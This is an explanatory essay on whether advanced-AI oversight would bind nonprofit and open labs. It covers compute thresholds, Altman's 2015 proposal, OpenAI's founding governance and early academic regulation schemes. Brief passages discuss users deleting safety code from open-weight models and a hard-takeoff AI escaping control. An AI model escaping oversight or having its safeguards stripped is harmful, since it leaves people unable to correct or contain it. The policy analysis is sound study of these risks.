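# Whether oversight of advanced AI would apply to nonprofit and open research labs

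## Labs, forms of oversight and the questions put to each case

Oversight of advanced AI means binding duties on the organisations that develop the most capable AI systems, and a public body that enforces those duties. They range from filling in a form to getting a permit before starting an experiment. People who draft such rules usually have large technology companies in mind, but universities, charities and small research companies also build AI systems, and some of them sell nothing or give away what they make. Whether a rule covers them depends on its wording, and drafters since 2015 have made very different choices about whom to include.

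Much of the argument concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its data well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without paying to train it again.

### Three properties of a lab

People debating small or public-spirited labs tend to confuse three properties. A nonprofit lab, usually a charity or university group, is not allowed to distribute profits to owners. An open lab has a policy of publishing its methods, code, data or weights. A mission-driven lab, whatever its legal form, says it puts a public purpose above profit.

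The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, has all three. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up in 2014 as a nonprofit, and Ai2 describes its mission as building research artifacts that "anyone can study and extend". On 30 November 2026, Ai2 announced a week of "fully open" releases. The next day it released a small research agent with 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* links to the model, code, data and a technical report. Ai2's future as a builder of large models is less secure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, its former chief executive and the head of its open language model, OLMo, are joining Microsoft, while its main funder prefers applied AI to costly work on frontier models. Industry funds some of Ai2's applied work. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*,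 reported a grant of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for an open-source climate tool.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has a stated mission but discloses very little about its work. On its website, it claims "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and adds that its business model shields the work from short-term commercial pressure. That falls somewhat short of a promise to put the public before profit, and SSI has investors who will want a return. One of them, the chip maker Nvidia, invested after "rare access" to "closely guarded research", according to *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). The deal is to raise SSI's computing power tenfold. In August 2026,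 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* still described the company's operations as a mystery, though one investor expected a first model within days.

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, has no fixed level of openness. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, launched it in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict what is true without having goals of its own. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, it chose the nonprofit form to insulate itself from market and government pressures, although the Canadian and German governments have now committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it. LawZero (2026) describes developing AI "as a global public good". It does publish research, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper setting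 out the mathematics behind its safety claims. But nonprofit status does not oblige a lab to release a trained system, and Bengio has given a reason LawZero might withhold one. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he credits open weights with speeding up safety research, including his own group's, and with spreading power more widely. He also warns that once dangerous abilities appear in an open-weight model, nobody can keep bad actors from using them, because a user can delete the code that contains the safety conditions.

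A lab can also be open without having the other two properties. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes Arcee AI, a startup that bet much of its remaining cash on a 33-day training run and then let users download the resulting model. Arcee and its competitors release free weights to win customers from Chinese rivals.

Openness is a matter of degree. A lab can publish only a paper, or it can add the code, the weights or the training data. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, argues that papers and data are less dangerous to share than code, since a reader can rarely rebuild a working system from a description. With present models, the same reasoning applies even more strongly to weights, which spare the user training, the most expensive step. Most releases go no further than the weights.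 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland went further and released weights, data and training code together. A law that favours "open" models therefore has to specify how much a lab must publish to qualify.

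### Forms of oversight, from light to heavy

The word "regulation" covers duties of very unequal weight. The table puts them in rough order of burden.

| Form | What the lab must do | What it means for a lab without sales |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority that it exists and what it trains | A form and a contact person |
| Reporting | Send in facts about training runs, test results or accidents | Staff time; a closed lab also gives up some secrecy |
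| Published safety plan | Write down how it will find and handle dangers, publish this and keep to it | It needs people able to run the tests, and its own words now bind it |
| Audit | Let outsiders check its records, models and security | Fees, plus access for strangers |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before it starts | Delay, during which a grant may run out |
| Prohibition | Refrain from the activity altogether | The line of research ends |

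The order is approximate, since a thorough annual audit can cost more than a licence that an office grants on request. The larger difference is between audit and licensing. Under the first four forms, a lab may begin work and answer for it afterwards, whereas under licensing it needs permission to begin, and under a prohibition it may not begin at all.

For an open lab, the moment of publication matters as much as the moment of training. A company that serves its model from its own computers can correct or withdraw it when an auditor finds a fault. A lab that has released the weights can post a better version and ask people to switch, but it can't change the copies already downloaded. An oversight regime therefore has to act before release to prevent harm from open weights.

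### What brings a lab under a rule

Every rule needs a trigger, a fact about the lab or its work that switches the duties on.

The simplest test is legal form. A statute can bind "companies", or exempt charities and universities by name. Either rule would exempt Ai2, a nonprofit, but not SSI, a company without sales, whatever they were building. Mixed structures make this test harder to apply. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and is now a for-profit business controlled by a nonprofit foundation, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). An exemption for nonprofits would have to specify whether it extends to a company that a nonprofit controls.

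A second option is to define the law's scope by an activity, such as training or releasing a model. The law then applies whether or not a lab sells anything, but it covers a student who trains a toy model over a weekend as well as a company with a hundred thousand chips. Drafters usually add a minimum size for this reason. They may also add a research exemption, which frees scientific research, or work before release, from duties that would otherwise apply.

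The commonest measure of size is training computation, which laws count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A compute threshold is the amount above which duties begin. A lab can estimate its position before it starts, with a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which software splits the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

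Suppose a university group trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (10^13), or 3 × 10^24, operations. That is 3% of 10^26, the threshold in several US laws and bills. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the group would use 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. A model the size of Ai2's new agent would have to train on about 4 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so a threshold of this kind leaves out much nonprofit work even without an explicit exemption for nonprofits.

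The rule covers one training run, excluding failed attempts and side experiments. For designs that use only part of the model on each token, it counts only the active parameters. If the same group took another lab's finished 50-billion-parameter model and trained it further on 10 billion tokens, the added training would take 3 × 10^21 operations, a thousandth of the original run. A law can count only the added training or include the original run as well. The choice matters to LawZero because it plans both to train small models from scratch and to adapt existing open-weight ones, according to 80000_Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

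A revenue threshold, by contrast, reserves the heavier duties for developers with a large income, on the theory that they can afford them. It would not cover a rich lab with no customers. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new independent labs that raised $23 billion between them in two years. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. SSI alone had reportedly raised $8 billion. For nonprofits, the difficulty is defining revenue, which may or may not include donations and government grants.

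A spending threshold closes that gap because it is based on what a lab spends on development. It would cover a lab like SSI once the money went into chips and salaries. But it could miss computing time that a lab does not pay for. The Swiss consortium trained its model on public supercomputers, and Ai2 receives cloud credits from Google. Unless the law counts this computing time at market value, a lab could train a very large model and report modest spending.

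Other rules apply only once a lab places a model on a market by supplying it to others. A lab may train any model and use it internally without triggering them. SSI would have no duties under these rules as long as it kept its work to itself. Ai2's duties would depend on whether a free download counts as supply.

A newer proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a score of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Such a test does not depend on a lab's sales, budget or legal form, which makes it the fairest of the triggers in principle, but it is also the hardest to apply because a lab learns a model's abilities only by training it.

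### Equal or lighter treatment

The case for equal treatment is that a model's dangers don't depend on its owner's tax status. A system that can help someone design a pathogen is as dangerous on a university's server as on a company's. Good intentions aren't enough to justify an exemption either. SSI says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but outsiders can't check whether safety stays ahead. Exemptions also encourage avoidance, since founders can choose their lab's legal form. Equal treatment would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this put it at a significant disadvantage and it didn't know whether other labs kept to similar standards. OpenAI has an interest in binding its rivals, but any cautious developer could face the same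 problem.

The argument for this side is stronger when the most capable models are released openly. Mozilla, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If a regime tested closed models strictly and exempted open ones, much the same abilities would reach the public untested a few months later. Most of the leading open models come from companies, however, so this is a reason to scrutinize open weights but has little bearing on nonprofits.

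Those who want lighter rules point first to budgets. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by spring 2026, according to 80000_Hours, while a frontier-scale version of its system would cost billions. A safety plan or an audit costs roughly the same for any lab, so the burden falls hardest on the smallest. Because this burden depends on size, a compute or spending threshold would address it. An exemption for nonprofits would address it badly, because some nonprofits are rich and many companies are poor.

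Public scrutiny is a better argument because it concerns something open labs do differently. Outsiders can examine the internals of an open model. One study that LawZero lists tested whether language models notice when someone tampers with their internal activity, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The study required access to the models' weights, so a rule that discouraged Ai2, which makes Olmo, from publishing would have deprived LawZero, another nonprofit, of part of its safety research. Nvidia, which sells chips and invests in open-weight companies, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Mint reports that the head of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, replied with general support and a warning about cyber and biological misuse. Scrutiny can find a model's faults but can't recall copies, so it is most useful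 while those faults are still harmless.

Academic freedom is the third ground, and it bears mainly on licensing. Researchers expect to choose their questions and publish their answers without the state's permission. An authority that licenses training runs in effect decides which experiments may take place, and it may refuse for bad reasons. The objection is strong against permits for papers or small models, but it weakens as experiments grow to the point where they could harm people who never agreed to take part.

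These arguments for leniency concern small scale, published work and freedom of inquiry, and any of them can apply to a company as well as a nonprofit.

### Five questions for each case

Three questions apply to each law or proposal. The first is whom it names, which may be companies, "developers", "persons" or everyone. The second is what triggers it, because the trigger often exempts labs that the law names. For example, a bill may name every developer but apply only above an income that no charity has. The third is what it requires of the lab, because an open lab that could easily meet a reporting requirement might not survive a licensing one.

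A statute may explicitly cover a university group but never be enforced against it, if officials can't tell that the group is training a model. Very large training runs are easier to detect than small ones because they need data centres and thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. Copying published weights leaves hardly any evidence.

The last question is whether such labs would accept the rule. Bengio, who heads a nonprofit lab, told Fortune (2026) that "there needs to be an agency" to oversee decisions about powerful AI, and that the arrangement must be international. His statement is evidence of goodwill, but it is weaker evidence of what his lab would do if the agency told it to stop a training run. The only good guide to that is how labs have behaved when keeping a rule or a promise went against their interests.

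## Sam Altman's 2015 proposal and the founding of OpenAI as a nonprofit

In early 2015, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley startup incubator. He generally thought governments regulated technology too much, but he made an exception for what he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). In a first blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to assume that SMI would never arrive or was definitely far off. A week later, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of SMI. By the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI, a nonprofit lab to which the regulation he proposed ought to apply.

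### What Altman asked governments to do

Altman wanted a new agency because he thought the US government had lost the trust of the technology industry. The agency would deal with deliberate misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control, and with accidents in which a superhuman machine intelligence behaved unpredictably.

Under Altman's 2015 proposal, officials would start by observing progress. They would look around the world for any "group" that seemed to be training a powerful system or getting help from one. They would also have companies working on superhuman machine intelligence demonstrate their current capabilities from time to time. The companies could keep their methods secret, so this reporting duty would be much lighter than an audit.

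Developers would face heavier duties beyond "a certain checkpoint". A government could then require them to work only on airgapped computers, which are cut off from outside networks. It could also require a person to approve each round of improvement if software could improve itself, and outside reviewers to check certain parts of the code. Altman doubted that any of this would stop much besides accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link.

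He also wanted rules for the first SMI. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect other SMIs under development but take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine, so he asked for a large research effort, with generous public funding for groups that complied, especially those working on safety.

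Altman never asked that labs get permission before starting work, so his proposal did not amount to licensing. He wrote little about publication, though he noted in passing that governments had classified privately developed knowledge before, as with the uranium enrichment method SILEX.

### Whether the proposal would bind a nonprofit

In Altman's proposal, only the duty to demonstrate capabilities is worded to apply to "companies". The search and the funding concern "groups", and the safeguards apply to anyone's development work. Under a literal reading, the agency could look for a university team and make it use airgapped machines after the checkpoint, but the team would never have to show officials what its system could do. This gap was probably accidental, since Altman presented the post as the start of a conversation and expected US companies to be involved in building the first SMI.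 Even a literal reading might have covered OpenAI, which called itself a nonprofit "research company" at its launch.

A bigger problem is that Altman didn't define the checkpoint, so a small lab couldn't know when the heavier duties began. The closest he came to a measure was a footnote on guessing when SMI might arrive, in which he assumes that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and that the average neuron fires 5 times a second. Multiplying the two gives 5 × 10^14 signals a second. If one signal counts as one operation, a single current data-centre chip is faster than that, and a checkpoint at this speed would cover almost every university AI group. Altman never suggested using the figure this way.

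An open lab would find some of those duties harder to meet than others. Code review would add little burden, since the lab publishes its code anyway. It could train on airgapped machines and publish afterwards, though it would have to stop developing in public with outside collaborators. The rule that the first SMI have no effect on the world is much harder to reconcile with openness. Anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the restriction, so a lab could not both obey the rule and release the system. For the same reason, a company could not sell the system.

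Altman expected the rules to work largely through financing. He argued that most venture firms and large technology companies don't want to break major laws, so most of the startups they back would presumably comply, as would the large companies themselves. This argument is plausible for investors, who lose their stake if a government shuts the lab down, but weaker for donors, who expect no financial return. A donor who believes strongly in a lab's mission might keep supporting it in defiance of a regulator.

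Donors can still put pressure on a lab. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an August 2017 exchange in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told his money manager to keep withholding his usual quarterly gift of $5 million. The founders were then negotiating over who would control a for-profit successor. Donors could use the same power to make a lab obey the law, but only if they chose to.

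Altman's argument still partly holds because of who he expected to build SMI. He thought a "lone wolf in a garage" was less likely to succeed than a group of very smart people with a lot of resources. Such a group has to get its resources from someone, whatever its legal form. According to a report by the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open AI*, OpenAI's backers included Amazon Web Services and pledged more than a billion dollars. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Large companies like these had strong reasons to obey major laws, so a government could have put pressure on a donor-funded lab through its suppliers.

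That pressure would work only if the lab needed a lot of computing. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk that massive clusters of computers helped but mattered less than powerful ideas. If he was right, a small team might have succeeded without buying anything a regulator would notice. In June 2017 he wrote that academic labs had once been able to compete with Google, but that a competitive lab now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI (2024) published both emails and one from July 2017 in which Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. As research became more expensive, Altman's enforcement argument became stronger for nonprofits too.

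### From a private promise to a board veto

The emails in which the founders planned OpenAI became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the lab and OpenAI's own replies. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order.

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the researchers would get startup-like pay and the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. He added: "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

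The promise covers both obeying rules and campaigning for them, and it makes no exception for nonprofits. But Altman made it privately to Musk, a possible funder who was known to fear AI, when no regulatory regime for advanced AI existed. Musk's lawyers later described the approach as feigned altruism. Altman had already called for regulation in a public post, which suggests he was sincere but doesn't prove it, because *First Amended Complaint* (2024), a filing in Musk's lawsuit, dates his first approach to Musk to early March, about when the post appeared.

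According to the complaint, that approach concerned an open letter to the US government on the need for regulation. Musk agreed to help, and the two men began asking his contacts to sign. By 24 June, Altman wanted to wait. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* prints his five-point plan for the lab, in which the letter comes last. Altman would release it once the lab was under way, with a message that starting the lab had made him think about the constraints the world needed. Musk would not have to sign, and Altman expected more people to support the letter after its release. Musk answered "Agree on all". The delay may have been tactically sensible, but it meant that the founders would start the lab before asking the government for regulation.

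It is unclear whether they ever published the letter, so it can't count as a public commitment by OpenAI. HackerNoon's *Elon Musk Alleges OpenAI Was a Bait and Switch Scheme* reproduces part of an earlier version of the complaint, which gives a publication date of 28 October 2015. Musk's lawyers repeated the passage in the amended version but dropped the claim about publication. The date also fits badly with Altman's plan, since OpenAI didn't announce its existence until 11 December. Neither version gives the letter's title or names any signatories.

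The June plan gave more detail on control inside the lab. Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. The lab would have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In October, Altman suggested a Safety Board that would start with Musk and himself and might add three others over the following year. Field reports that he called it the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

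On 20 November, Altman proposed giving a similar power to the board of directors, which would consist of Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders elected by the board. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator and that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He didn't comment on the consent rule, and the exchange doesn't show whether it ever entered the bylaws.

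Even on paper, this check was much narrower than the one Altman had wanted from governments, because it applied only to release. In his blog post he had worried about a system behaving unpredictably during development, when the board would have had no formal say. The directors were also poor judges of their own lab. Musk was its main funder, Altman its organiser and Sutskever its leading scientist, and they would choose the outsiders. A regulator could have refused a release that all of them wanted.

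### What the founders said in public

Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The announcement described a nonprofit that could concentrate on benefiting humanity because it did not need to generate a financial return. The certificate of incorporation, as HackerNoon reproduces it, said that the corporation would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". Field's version of the filing has "distribute" in place of "open source". Both versions contain the qualifier, which left OpenAI free to decide what to share.

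Altman was less guarded in the interview he and Musk gave Levy for the launch. He expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence and said that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". Yet three weeks earlier he had proposed a procedure for withholding dangerous work.

Levy asked whether openness would give power to a "Dr. Evil". Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs working together would stop the occasional bad actor. He worried more about a single AI far more powerful than the rest, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. On this theory, safety comes from a balance of power, and no regulator is needed as long as defenders can act in time.

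The research team was more careful in a question session on Reddit, which Futurism reprinted. When a user asked whether OpenAI would have an ethics committee, Sutskever said it would build one, starting with a "seed committee" of Musk and Altman. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, said OpenAI would put safety first if it came into irreconcilable conflict with openness. He also promised transparency about any change of approach, unless transparency seemed unsafe. This exception would let the lab stop publishing without telling anyone. Neither man mentioned a role for an outside authority in his answer.

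### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Scott Alexander attacked the open policy on his blog, Slate Star Codex, within a week of the launch. In *Should AI Be Open?*, he imagined financial and intellectual elites in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists discover a design that anyone can build from car parts, and the elites send the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

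His argument compares two developers. Dr. Good understands the principles of powerful AI but wants to spend years testing before he builds it. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he would win a fair race. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join him and give him a lead. But if he publishes what he knows, Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it on his own supercomputer. Dr. Good then loses his lead, and the most careless developer determines how soon powerful AI is built.

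The strength of this argument depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander granted that if AI improves slowly and people can correct it as they go, many similar systems will probably coexist, and OpenAI's policy makes the most sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from modest to superhuman ability too quickly for anyone to test it properly. Spreading access would then be no defence, because there would be little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled.

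Alexander also thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of monopoly. If AI advanced slowly, he argued, the government could break up a company that became too powerful or pass rules against exploitation. He was relying on ordinary public oversight in the same situation where openness was supposed to help. He asked for less oversight of dangerous research, hoping only that OpenAI had a process for deciding which results to withhold.

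On 2 January 2016, a correspondent sent Musk the essay, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour and largely conceded the point. He wrote that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

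The founders acknowledged that their openness had limits. On Reddit, Sutskever gave the same explanation of the name and said that OpenAI would be very careful about sharing a discovery that made malicious systems easy to build. In March 2016, Brockman drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was best in the short term but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Neither man mentioned the recruiting motive in these answers.

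Sutskever's policy addresses Alexander's concern but makes oversight harder. If a lab publishes less as its systems become more powerful, outsiders can scrutinize it less as the risks grow, and unless a regulator steps in, only the lab's own board is left to oversee it. A permanent legal exemption for open labs would have been a mistake in this case, because OpenAI would have qualified while its leaders already expected it to become less open. The nonprofit form was not permanent either. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI published, Brockman proposed that it be a nonprofit until the end of that year, a for-profit from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date.

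### What the promise covered

The founders made commitments on both external regulation and internal control, but they developed only their plan for internal control. Altman's commitment to external regulation consisted of one sentence in a private email and a letter that may never have appeared. The plan for internal control went through several drafts, from the group of five in June to the board veto in November, and internal control was the only kind of oversight that the research team described on Reddit.

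Altman had publicly asked for a regulator, but none existed. Even without one, OpenAI could have invited officials to see its systems or hired outsiders to review its code, as Altman's post had recommended. His governance plans of June, October and November included neither step.

Musk's lawsuit didn't establish whether the founding promises were binding, because a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Altman's sentence about regulation is easier to interpret than to enforce. "All regulation" leaves no exception for rules that a lab considers badly designed, but Musk's amended complaint accuses OpenAI of later helping to defeat a safety bill in California.

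## Academic proposals before 2017 and the objection that research cannot be policed

Scholars had been debating controls on advanced AI for several years before Altman's 2015 post. They wrote mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. None of the main proposals distinguished nonprofit labs from other labs. Some would have covered any research project, and others only products on the market. Critics doubted that a government could find the research.

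### Review boards, treaties and bans

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the early ideas and was first issued as a technical report in 2013. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit lab in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville.

Yampolskiy and a co-author had earlier suggested copying the institutional review boards that oversee university research in medicine and the social sciences. A board would examine projects that might lead to AGI and could supervise them, limit their funding or ban them, while encouraging work on safety. Universities already have such boards, so the oversight would probably have applied to academic groups first. It would not have covered private labs, whether charities or companies, unless lawmakers also set up boards outside the universities.

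The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, the review requirement applies to the project, regardless of who owns the lab. Posner's proposal is much closer to licensing than anything Altman asked for.

"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" describes a treaty proposed by a scholar named Wilson as possibly the most detailed plan at the time. A body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If there was, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also wanted ethical oversight of researchers and a mechanism for overseeing scientific publications. The publication mechanism would affect an open lab most, because it could restrict what the lab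 published even when the research was legal.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued for stopping AGI research and cited Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s, as a precedent. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that Japan later fought in the Second World War. The programmer Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful computer hardware and destroying existing processors, but later decided this couldn't work.

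Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected bans because no society had permanently given up a comparable general-purpose technology. They supported regulation but admitted that they didn't know which kind would be most effective. They also thought rules for AI applications would probably not extend to basic research, which would leave a lab that sells nothing without any oversight.

### Scherer's certification agency

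In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, proposed a scheme that deals mainly with applications. A statute would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be optional, but developers of uncertified systems would face much greater liability if their systems hurt someone.

A developer seeking certification would test its system under the agency's rules and submit the results with the complete source code. The agency would run its own tests and could limit certification to certain uses. If a certified system later caused harm, the victim would have to prove negligence. Liability for an uncertified system would be strict, meaning the victim wouldn't have to prove fault. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full loss from any one organisation that developed, distributed, sold or operated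 the system. That organisation would then have to pursue the others for their share.

Strict liability would apply to uncertified programs "offered for commercial sale or use". A charity that published only papers would not be liable. An open lab that released a model might be, because a company could build the model into a paid product. On a broad reading, the lab would then be part of the product's chain of development, and a victim could sue it for the full damages.

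Certification would protect such a lab. Scherer wanted courts to determine when a product departed from its certified version. Defendants responsible for the system before then would keep their limited liability, so the lab would not be strictly liable for its users' changes. But he suggested that a developer might lose protection if it sold a system to a distributor without a licence forbidding modification. If the agency extended this licence requirement to free downloads, an open lab could hardly comply, since it releases models partly to let others modify them.

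Scherer proposed treating research separately by exempting testing before certification from strict liability, as long as it took place in a closed environment. The agency might exclude networked computers, robots and systems above "a certain threshold of computational power" from the exemption. This is an early form of compute threshold, though he gave no number. The exemption would be less useful to an open lab than to a secretive one with modest computers, because publishing a system takes it out of the closed environment.

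The scheme's main weakness is that liability deters only developers with something to lose. A small charity might go bankrupt after the first lawsuit, and Scherer's fund for the victims of insolvent developers would cover only certified systems. Damages are also useless after a large enough catastrophe. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, a stricter system modelled on drug approval might be necessary. Even then, he described the agency's approval as a condition of sale, so a lab that sold nothing could operate without it.

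### McGinnis's grants for safe research

In *Accelerating AI*, John McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted the American government to pay for safe research instead of restricting dangerous research. He called for it to support "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not use its autonomy to endanger people. He thought officials knew too little to write requirements for such a system, or even to define it well enough to offer a prize. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would therefore choose which research proposals to fund, much as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine, and would pick projects that both advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards.

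This would bind only labs that took the money. University groups and charities often depend on grants, so a funder's conditions would affect them strongly, while a rich company could ignore the programme. McGinnis hoped that friendly AI projects would keep a head start in computing power and help guard against other kinds of AI. But he wanted the programme to start as something "quite modest and inexpensive", so it is hard to see how those projects could keep a lead over well-funded companies.

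McGinnis compared his position with that of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety nonprofit where Sotala worked after it was renamed. Both thought giving up the technology was infeasible, but McGinnis read the institute as preferring that the government not intervene in AI at all. The institute was thus apparently sceptical of public oversight, although one of its researchers later co-wrote a survey in favour of regulation.

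### Hibbard's petition for transparent AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested combining open-source development of AGI with regulation. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on an open-source AGI project, favoured openness instead of regulation. In March 2016, Hibbard asked members of an online group called Transparent AI to publicise a petition that would have made openness a duty (Hibbard 2016, *Getting the word out about the petition*).

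Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected that the petition combined transparency with openness. She considered it very important for people to know what an AI system is used for and how it works. But she warned that if the code of an advanced system were published, laypeople might do harm with buggy code, and bad actors might exploit code that had no safeguards against them.

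A duty to publish would burden secretive labs more than open ones, reversing the usual pattern. A lab like Ai2 could meet most of it without changing what it does, but Safe Superintelligence would have to give up its secrecy. The duty would also take away an open lab's freedom to stop publishing when its work became dangerous. Krakovna quoted an OpenAI researcher who valued that freedom: "We are not obligated to share everything". Two months earlier, Sutskever had made private plans to use that freedom.

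Krakovna's distinction shows how a regulator could get transparency without publication. Under Scherer's certification process, a developer would show its code to officials, who would not need to publish it. Scherer also mentioned "AI sunshine laws", which would require designers to disclose code to the public so that anyone could look for dangers. These laws are closer to Hibbard's approach and have the drawback Krakovna identified.

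### Five arguments that enforcement would fail

Critics of regulation had several reasons for thinking it wouldn't work, only some of which depended on advanced AI being cheap to build.

Another objection, which does not depend on cost, is that the research to be regulated is hard to define. Scherer found no widely accepted definition of artificial intelligence, and the leading textbook offered eight. Goertzel and Pitt argued that no clear line separates AGI from narrower systems, and the sociologist James Hughes saw no clear line between safe and dangerous research either. This is a bigger problem for a small open collaboration than for a large lab that advertises its ambitions. DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, said its mission was to "solve intelligence", so any sensible definition would include it. Volunteers improving a general-purpose learning program might not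 know whether the law applied to them.

Scherer replied that lawmakers often have to define imprecise terms, and their definitions usually cover somewhat too much or too little. Under his proposal, the agency would write the definition, the legislature would ratify it, and the agency would review it periodically. This is a good answer for finished products, which officials can examine, but it is less convincing for research, because McGinnis was probably right that scientists can't easily predict which discoveries will advance AI.

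The objection that AI research needs no visible equipment depended most on the research being cheap. A nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure, but McGinnis wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage" and that institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it. Scherer thought even this overstated the cost, since anyone with a fairly modern computer and an internet connection could contribute from a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. If they were right, inspectors might never find a small group, though a large lab with offices and a payroll would still be easy to find.

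Replies at the time to the objection that AI research cannot be policed relied on the fact that contributing to an AI project is much easier than building the most advanced system. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which governments might detect without mass surveillance. Scherer noted that Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics companies it bought in 2013 and 2014. He expected the most significant advances to come from large, visible organisations. Altman shared this expectation when he counted on investors to keep labs within the law.

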